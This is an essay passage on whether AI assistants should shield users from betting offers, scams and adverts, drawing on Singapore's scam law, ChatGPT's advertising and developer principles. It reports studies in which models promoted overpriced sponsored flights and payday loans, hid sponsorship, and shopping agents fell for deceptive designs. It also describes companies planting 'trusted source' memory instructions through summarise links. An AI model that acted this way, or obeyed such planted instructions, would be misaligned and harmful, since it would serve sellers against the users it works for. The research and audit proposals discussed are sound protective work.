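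Telling people about a default may not remove its influence. Dworkin cites a study of end-of-life care in which a default worked just as well when people knew that defaults are usually effective and that someone had chosen this one for that reason. Asking Dana to choose during setup, with neither option preselected, would therefore respect her more than choosing for her and then telling her. She might choose hastily, but the assistant could ask again after a month.

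Good intentions also don't excuse bad methods. An assistant that hid the "Continue" button, or told Dana how disappointed her sister would be, would be manipulating her, just as the bookmaker might be. People are poor judges of manipulation when they like the cause. Dworkin describes experiments by Fox and Tannenbaum in which people on the political left mostly supported nudges illustrated with a liberal aim and opposed them when the aim was conservative, while people on the right did the reverse. Non-gamblers who see nothing manipulative in guilt-tripping a gambler may be making the same mistake.

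### Dana's limit, and Dana without one

Suppose Dana set a £50 weekly limit last Sunday and agreed that any request to raise it would have to wait until the next afternoon. At 00:40 she asks the assistant to lift it. The assistant should refuse, tell her when the limit can change, and offer to stop talking about it. The next afternoon it should do as she asks, even if it thinks she is making a mistake.

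The assistant should make Dana wait only if she agreed to that beforehand. If she said on Sunday that £50 was her limit, without asking anyone to enforce it, the assistant can remind her of what she said but should then let her bet. The assistant also needs a way to correct its own mistakes at any hour, such as confusing a taxi fare with a betting deposit.

If Dana has never set a limit or asked for help, the assistant should deliver the bookmaker's message normally. If she tells it to place a bet, it can ask once whether she is sure, then place it. A soft paternalist might allow a short compulsory pause if she had placed 60 bets in two hours, because she could be too absorbed to think. That is defensible, but the assistant would be overriding a clear instruction based on a guess. It would be better to mention the 60 bets, which she can check, and wait until the next afternoon to suggest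 a limit.

In another version of the story, Dana is calm, sticks to a budget and likes betting late because the house is quiet. The assistant should leave her alone. It might predict that she would be happier and richer if she took up the piano instead of betting, but acting on that would be hard paternalism. The assistant can't be certain that she is calm, but Mill would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to interfere with an adult of sound mind, so Dana shouldn't have to prove it. If she says she doesn't want to hear about limits again, the assistant should stop mentioning them.

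### A fraud victim who insists on paying

The hardest case is a person who insists on sending money to a fraudster. According to Sun Xueling, the minister who introduced Singapore's Protection from Scams Bill, victims made the transfers themselves in 86% of the scams reported there in the first nine months of 2024, and those scams accounted for 94% of the losses. In *Second Reading of the Protection From Scams Bill* (2025), she describes a 64-year-old woman who met a man online. He said he worked on an oil rig and would come to Singapore to marry her. She sent him about S$400,000 over roughly two years, and kept paying after her family and the police told her it was a scam.

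Under the Act, which came into force on 1 July 2025, police can order banks to stop such a person from moving money or borrowing. According to the text in LawPlayer's *Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2025), an officer must have reason to believe that the victim will give money to a scammer, and the order must be necessary to protect them. Each order lasts up to 30 days, and police can extend it up to five times, for a maximum of 180 days. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025), police may use an order only as a last resort. Victims can apply for money to live on and can appeal to the Commissioner of Police, but the freeze continues during the appeal.

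This case is much closer to Mill's bridge than Dana's bet is, because the woman thinks she is sending money to a fiancé, and he doesn't exist.

However, the police had already warned the woman of the risk repeatedly, and she hadn't believed them. If soft paternalism allows only a warning, they should have let her pay, but if it allows them to hold her until she understands the facts, they could keep holding her. The more protective view seems right, because hearing a warning from people you think are mistaken isn't the same as knowing the risk. But that view is also more dangerous, because officials who are wrong could keep restraining someone for as long as she disagreed with them.

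Hazel Poa (2025), a member of parliament who supported the bill, tried to address this worry in *Speech on Protections from Scams Bill by NCMP Hazel Poa*. Poa proposed letting people opt out if they applied in person, had a counselling session and waited 30 days. Like the wait before Dana can loosen her limit, this would have given people a slow way out that a scammer couldn't easily rush.

The government didn't adopt the opt-out. Sun Xueling replied that the time limit already balanced protection with autonomy, since an order must end after the last extension even if the victim is still determined to pay. After that, she said, "the responsibility must lie with the individual". But a victim may be just as deceived after the 180 days are up. The limit makes better sense as a safeguard in case the police are wrong, and because they can't watch someone for ever.

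Police have rarely issued restriction orders. Sun Xueling expected five to ten a month. In *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025*, Shanmugam (2026) reports 12 in the first seven and a half months, or about 1.6 a month. Nine were still in force. Of the three that had ended, police lifted one because they thought the person was no longer at risk, and two reached the maximum number of extensions. Three cases are too few to show how often the extra time changes someone's mind.

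The orders also restrict ordinary spending. Ten of the 12 people had to ask the police for their own money to cover daily expenses, because banks said they would need major system changes to restrict only some payments. An assistant could refuse to pay one suspicious account and still pay the rent.

But an assistant has less evidence than the police, it has no authority to freeze accounts, and there is no process for appealing its decisions. If it has strong evidence of fraud, it should refuse to send the payment itself, explain what looks wrong, and help the user check the story with someone the supposed fiancé didn't suggest. Goh (2026) notes in *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* that scammers coach victims on what to tell bank staff, so the assistant should give little weight to her saying that she is sure. If she has agreed to a delay for suspicious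 payments, it should apply that too, but leave any longer delay to her bank or the police.

Singapore's lawmakers have also kept a stricter standard for freezing a victim's accounts than for shutting down a scammer's. In September 2026 they gave the police new powers over scam accounts, according to CNA's *Police get powers to order banks, telcos to share info* (2026). The Parliament of Singapore's *Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (2026) lets officers act against those accounts on suspicion, but does not change the two conditions for restricting victims' accounts. Dana's assistant could likewise require less evidence to hold back a stranger's message than to hold back her money.

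### What makes shielding legitimate

These cases suggest five conditions, though people who accept all of them could still disagree about how to apply them.

| Condition | What it means for Dana | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Prior consent | She turned the protection on and knew how it would work | Whether strong evidence of fraud justifies acting without it |
| Openness | She can see what the assistant held back, and why | Whether she also needs to know how it influences her |
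| Exit | She can end any limit after a wait that she agreed to | How long a wait she can bind herself to |
| Proportion | Heavier responses need larger losses, or ones she can't reverse | Whether £50 should count for more if she is poor |
| Honest means | It gives her reasons and doesn't play on guilt or fear | Whether a helpful default exploits her inertia |

A hard paternalist would reject the exit condition for someone with a severe gambling disorder, who might use every exit until the money was gone. For that person, a one-day wait may be useless and a year-long block much better. But she can choose the year-long block herself. Hard and soft paternalists disagree only about someone who has had the choice explained to her, understands it, and turns the block down.

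A more awkward problem with relying on prior consent is that Dana also ticked a box to receive her bookmaker's marketing. It would be inconsistent to dismiss that tick as meaningless while treating the one that turned on her assistant's protection as what she really wants. *Situating Vulnerability* warns that apparent consent isn't evidence of autonomy, and that applies to both boxes. The assistant has a better claim to her consent than the bookmaker does only if it asks her again from time to time, shows her what she has missed, and makes the protection as easy to refuse as to accept.

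## Can users trust the assistant to serve their interests?

Dana's consent to being protected means little if the company that makes her assistant earns more when the protection fails. An assistant that holds back her betting offers may keep a record of her weak moments, which is the information a persuader would most want, and the company could sell advertisers the chance to reach her at 00:40.

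### How the assistant's maker gets paid

Advertisers pay the maker when Dana notices an advert or buys something, so the maker has a reason to show her adverts when she is most likely to respond. Sales commissions depend even more directly on purchases. Suppose the maker earns £2 on every order she places through the assistant, and a midnight pause stops eight orders in every 100. The maker then loses £16 in commission for every 100 orders. If Dana would have returned all eight, and shops take back the commission on returned goods, the maker loses nothing. But nobody can return a losing bet, so a maker that earned commission from a bookmaker would lose money on every bet its assistant prevented.

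Subscriptions fit Dana's interests better, because she will probably keep paying for an assistant she is glad to have. But she is most likely to cancel at 00:40, when the assistant is refusing to lift her limit, and a company that wants to prevent cancellations might have the assistant lift it. The company might also make leaving unpleasant, as companion apps do when they plead with users who say goodbye.

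Training can cause similar problems even if nobody pays for the result. The maker may reward its model for replies that users like, and at 00:40 Dana will probably give a thumbs up to the reply that lifts her limit. In an experiment with simulated users, Williams and colleagues showed that this kind of training can teach a model to encourage the people who are easiest to tempt.

### Adverts in ChatGPT

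OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 21 October they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Since May 2025, Google has also shown desktop users adverts in AI Overviews, the AI summaries in its search results.

OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that labelled adverts appear below answers on the Free plan and the cheaper paid plan, Go, but not on other paid plans. Advertisers can't see people's chats, and OpenAI states that adverts run on separate systems and don't influence ChatGPT's answers. Osmundson (2026) describes in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* how a language model interprets what the user wants over several turns of the conversation and runs the auction between advertisers. If users leave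 personalisation on, the system can also draw on their past chats and ChatGPT's memory of them.

The current rules do keep adverts away from many distressed users. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, bars adverts from conversations that show personal vulnerability, such as grief, loneliness, relationship distress or serious financial hardship. It also bars them where someone shows significant mental distress or an unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. The policy allows no adverts in conversations about gambling and bans adverts for betting, although a casino resort may be able to advertise its hotel rooms or entertainment.

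These rules would protect Dana well if she told ChatGPT about her £200 loss, but less well if she only asked for help choosing a coat. The policy's examples don't include tiredness or the time of night, and a passing reference to a sensitive subject doesn't necessarily prevent adverts. Approved American lenders can advertise personal loans, so someone who mentions in passing that money is tight this month might see a loan advert, depending on how the system classifies the conversation.

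OpenAI has to detect vulnerability to keep adverts away from vulnerable people, and an exploitative advertiser would pay for the same information. The detection also has to be reliable. If 2% of a million conversations are sensitive and the system catches 95% of them, it would still treat 1,000 sensitive conversations as suitable for adverts. OpenAI's policy describes human review and monitoring for mistakes, but gives no error rates.

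The advertising system could also learn to favour users' weak moments without anyone intending it, as the imaginary bookmaker's software did. OpenAI selects adverts partly by their expected "outcomes". *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), a news summary of a company announcement, describes new tools that help advertisers report who bought something. Nothing published shows that the system has learned to favour tired or upset users, and it would be less likely to do so if it received data on returns and complaints as well as purchases.

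### What developers want their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, is stricter about the assistant's own conduct. Its 2025 versions instruct models not to steer users toward the model's own agenda, including by psychological manipulation, and not to treat selling more OpenAI products as a goal.

Anthropic published a similar document, its constitution for the model Claude, in January 2026. It forbids Claude to influence people by exploiting their psychological weaknesses, and says people should return to Claude because it helps them, not out of compulsion. A business that builds a product on Claude can restrict what Claude does for customers but can't turn it against their basic interests.

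Google DeepMind's *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), by Iason Gabriel and colleagues, addresses the same problem by treating alignment as a relationship between the assistant, its user, its developer and society. It considers an assistant misaligned if it serves its developer at the user's expense, even if it works exactly as the developer intended.

The Model Spec and the constitution mainly cover what the model does to people. Their guidance on third parties is largely that the model shouldn't take orders from text it comes across, such as an email. So if the bookmaker's message contained an instruction to place a bet, Dana's assistant should ignore it. But the actual message is aimed at Dana, and a rule about whose orders to follow doesn't determine whether the assistant should show it to her. Her own instructions can determine that, because both companies want their models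 to follow users' reasonable requests, such as holding some messages until 5 p.m.

### Do models behave that way?

A model with good principles may still act against users' interests when a company asks it to sell something. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as booking assistants and suggested that they prioritise flights from sponsoring airlines. The sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as an equivalent one, yet 18 of the models recommended it more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

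In another test, a user in serious financial trouble asked for advice. The researchers had told each model to promote payday lenders when this was "necessary for the user's benefit". Every model they report on except Claude 4.5 Opus promoted the loans more than 60% of the time. Claude almost never did, so a model can refuse. But when Claude brought up a sponsored flight that the user hadn't asked about, it almost always failed to mention the sponsorship.

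Instructing a model to serve only the customer's interests doesn't always work. Most models became more favourable to the customer when given this instruction, but in most cases GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight more often than they had without it.

Wu and colleagues put the sponsor's wishes into the model's instructions, whereas OpenAI keeps the adverts in ChatGPT separate, so these tests don't describe ChatGPT's adverts. They are a better guide to what might happen if a travel site or lender built its own chatbot. The loan test also doesn't show whether distress made the models more willing to promote loans, because every user in it had money troubles.

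*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on ten open models, which anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models. The open models promoted payday loans in 95.8% of 1,000 trials, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200. The researchers counted any reply that mentioned the loans as promotion, even if it warned against them. After checking 30 replies, they estimated that this error affected fewer than 2%, but 30 is too few to establish that. Even if none of the 30 was a warning, the true share of warnings could be around 10%, which would still leave a very high rate of promotion.

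Maier, Sopa and colleagues also found an easy defence. When users first asked for a neutral comparison table, the open models' sponsored flight recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0%, probably because the table showed that the sponsored flight cost twice as much. But users have to think of asking, which may be harder for someone who is upset at midnight. Someone asking how to pay the rent also isn't comparing products, and the researchers conclude that safety training is the only remaining defence against the loan promotions.

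### Can sellers persuade the assistant?

Even a loyal assistant could serve Dana badly if sellers can fool it. It should be less vulnerable to timing than she is, because software doesn't get tired or chase its losses. If she asked it on a calm afternoon to buy a coat by the weekend, it wouldn't matter whether a shop's best offer arrived at noon or midnight. But sellers can look for weaknesses the assistant always has. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) points out that AI agents' biases are uniform and consistent, so a seller who finds a trick that works on one customer's assistant can use it on everyone with the same model, at any hour.

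*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that shop for their users on nine simulated marketplaces. Every task had one best product, such as the cheapest laptop that met the user's requirements. The researchers then added eight kinds of steering that real marketplaces use, including sponsored positions, hidden costs and claims that stock was running out, while keeping the products, prices and request the same.

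Deceptive designs also work better on agents than on people in some tests. *DECEPTICON* tested agents and people on 700 web tasks containing such designs, 100 of them from real websites. The table gives error rates from both studies.

| Test | Agents, no steering | Agents, with steering | People, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAVEAT: missed the best product, average | 21.4% | 82.7% | not tested |
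| CAVEAT: missed the best product, strongest of five models | 9.0% | 46.2% | not tested |
| DECEPTICON: fell for a design, generated sites | 0% | 60–79% | 31% |
| DECEPTICON: fell for a design, real sites | not tested | 55–71% | 33% |
| DECEPTICON: fell for false urgency, generated sites | 0% | 50–88% | 23% |

The CAVEAT figures may overstate the harm. An agent that missed the best laptop often bought another that met the user's stated requirements, so the user might have lost only a few pounds. The false urgency figures are more worrying for Dana, because her free bet has a 30-minute countdown.

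Some betting sites add extra steps to setting a deposit limit, and those steps could also stop her assistant from setting one. In DECEPTICON, artificial obstacles like these were the most effective design against agents, succeeding 86% to 100% of the time, compared with 44% against people.

Agents look less gullible in *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025), which added deceptive designs to 55 real shopping and consumer sites and tested five agents and 29 people. Both groups avoided preselected extras, confusing wording and hidden information less than half the time, but avoided more obvious tricks, such as guilt-inducing buttons, more than 85% of the time. One reason for the difference may be that DECEPTICON used an AI agent's results to make its generated designs harder to avoid. That can't be the only reason, since agents also did much worse than people on its designs from real sites.

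It is also unclear whether more capable models resist these designs better. In DECEPTICON, larger models and those that reasoned for longer fell for more of the designs. But in CAVEAT, agents did better with more reasoning, and GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate on one marketplace rose from 51.7% at low effort to 90% at high effort. The results may differ partly because the researchers ran the tests at different times. All the GPT-5 versions in CAVEAT scored zero at low effort, and improvement began only with GPT-5.5, which DECEPTICON didn't include.

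But even GPT-5.6-Sol failed under steering when it had to search widely. With more than 2,000 products spread over 88 pages of results, it found the best one 90% of the time without steering. With steering, it stopped on the first page in all 50 attempts and never found the best product.

A product's position seems to matter more to AI shopping agents than an advertising label. When Li and colleagues moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top, agents went from never buying it to buying it in 48 of 60 attempts. Yet *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) cites a finding that shopping agents mark down products labelled "Sponsored" and favour those the platform endorses. A marketplace could exploit both tendencies by selling prominent positions and calling them recommendations. More careful agents might be harder to sway. In *Does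 Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) found that ranking has less effect on what AI agents look at than on what people look at, and that it affects the agents' choices mainly when they use little reasoning effort.

Better procedures also help. Li and colleagues made agents write down the user's goal before browsing and check their decision before buying. This raised GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate on the large catalogue from zero to 80%. Dana's assistant could follow a similar routine, checking every purchase against what she asked for on a calm afternoon.

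### Recommendations planted in memory

Some companies have tried to influence assistants before the user asks a question. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported 50 attempts over 60 days by 31 companies, all real businesses. The companies' websites or emails offered a link to summarise a page with the user's assistant, but the link also contained a request for the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

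Microsoft counted attempts, not successes, and noted that some of the behaviour it saw earlier no longer worked. A request that did succeed could have an effect for months. If Dana's assistant remembered a betting tips site as a trusted source, it might let the site's offers through while holding everyone else's. She can usually read and delete what an assistant has stored, but she would have to suspect something first. An assistant could help by recording where each memory came from and asking her before it saved anything that praised a company.

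### Duties of loyalty

Doctors and lawyers, who know their clients' weaknesses and act on their behalf, are fiduciaries, meaning the law requires them to put their clients' interests before their own. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the law professor Jack Balkin argued that online companies that collect sensitive information and invite people's trust should owe similar duties. An assistant fits this idea better than a social network does, because it carries out its user's instructions. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* likewise calls for AI agents to owe the duties that human agents owe.

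Lina Khan and David Pozen make the best-known criticism in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argue that company directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, and that a company that depends on targeted advertising can't also be loyal to the people it targets. They also worry that a vague duty would improve such companies' image and distract lawmakers from breaking up their power. Balkin replies that companies may pursue profit only within the law, so a legal duty to users would come first.

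Balkin seems right that the law can rank the two duties, but Khan and Pozen are right that a vague duty would be hard to enforce. A court might struggle to decide what loyalty requires when Dana demands at 00:40 that her assistant lift her limit. A narrower duty would be easier to apply. It would bar the maker from using signs of a user's moment of weakness to sell her anything, and from letting anyone else do so. A court could then ask what data the advertising system used, without having to decide whether Dana's limit or her demand to lift it reflected what she really wanted.

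Companies could also weaken such duties through consent. The Capitol Forum gives the example of an estate agent, who can't properly represent both buyer and seller, though many American states allow this if both sides agree. If ticking a box counted as consent for an assistant to serve advertisers as well as users, the duty would protect few people. Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* argues that agents must work for their users, or users must understand when they don't. The second option relies on disclosure, which barely reduced the chatbot's persuasiveness in the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues.

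### Separation and audit

Keeping adverts out of the model's answers would prevent the behaviour Wu and colleagues found, if the separation is real. It wouldn't stop the maker from choosing a user's moment of weakness to show an advert below an honest answer. To prevent that, the advertising system would also have to ignore signs of the user's state, except when deciding not to show an advert.

Outsiders can't easily check either kind of separation. *TourMart* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI travel agents, explains why companies' usual safeguards don't solve this problem. A disclosure banner leaves the recommendation unchanged, outsiders can't inspect internal rules, and experiments that compare sales don't distinguish helpful suggestions from harmful ones, because both end in a booking.

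An independent auditor could run pairs of conversations about coats that are identical except that in one the user mentions she has barely slept, and then compare the adverts. Other pairs could differ only in the time of day. If adverts normally appeared in 10% of conversations, the auditor would need about 3,800 conversations in each group to detect a rise to 12% reliably, which software could easily run. The test would work only if the assistant's maker could not recognise the test accounts.

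Auditors would need to publish their code as well as their results. When Maier, Sopa and colleagues repeated the flight experiment, they found that small technical choices changed the results greatly. One setting made models appear to recommend the sponsored flight 4.7% of the time, while the original results implied about 65%. A company could use a mistake like that to pass an audit.

### Who gets a loyal assistant

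If users pay for an assistant, the company behind it doesn't need adverts, though it may still be tempted to take commissions. Subscriptions also leave out many of the people who most need protection, since someone who has gambled away the rent is unlikely to buy one. OpenAI argues that adverts pay for wider access, and a free assistant with adverts may indeed help a poor user more than a subscription she can't afford.

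Advertising revenue per user still seems small. OpenAI reported in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that adverts were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, when ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. That is less than $1 a year per user, counting subscribers who never see adverts. The figure will probably grow as adverts spread, and so will the pressure to exploit good moments for selling.

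Free ChatGPT users can turn adverts off in exchange for fewer daily messages and no access to tools such as image generation. When they reach their limit, ChatGPT may offer to restore access if they turn adverts back on. Someone relying on a free assistant for help could get that offer late at night, in the middle of a difficult conversation. Companies could avoid this by not counting protective features towards the limit, and by waiting until the next day to offer to turn adverts back on.

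An assistant that runs on the user's own phone would avoid adverts and keep her data private, but the models that fit on a phone are weaker. Even with the careful routine that Li and colleagues designed, an open model too large for most phones bought the best product only 4.2% of the time, and 22.9% after extra training. A phone-based assistant would therefore be a poor choice for shopping on a marketplace that steers its customers. But holding betting offers until 5 p.m. takes very little intelligence, so phone makers could build that into every handset at almost no cost, with no subscription needed.
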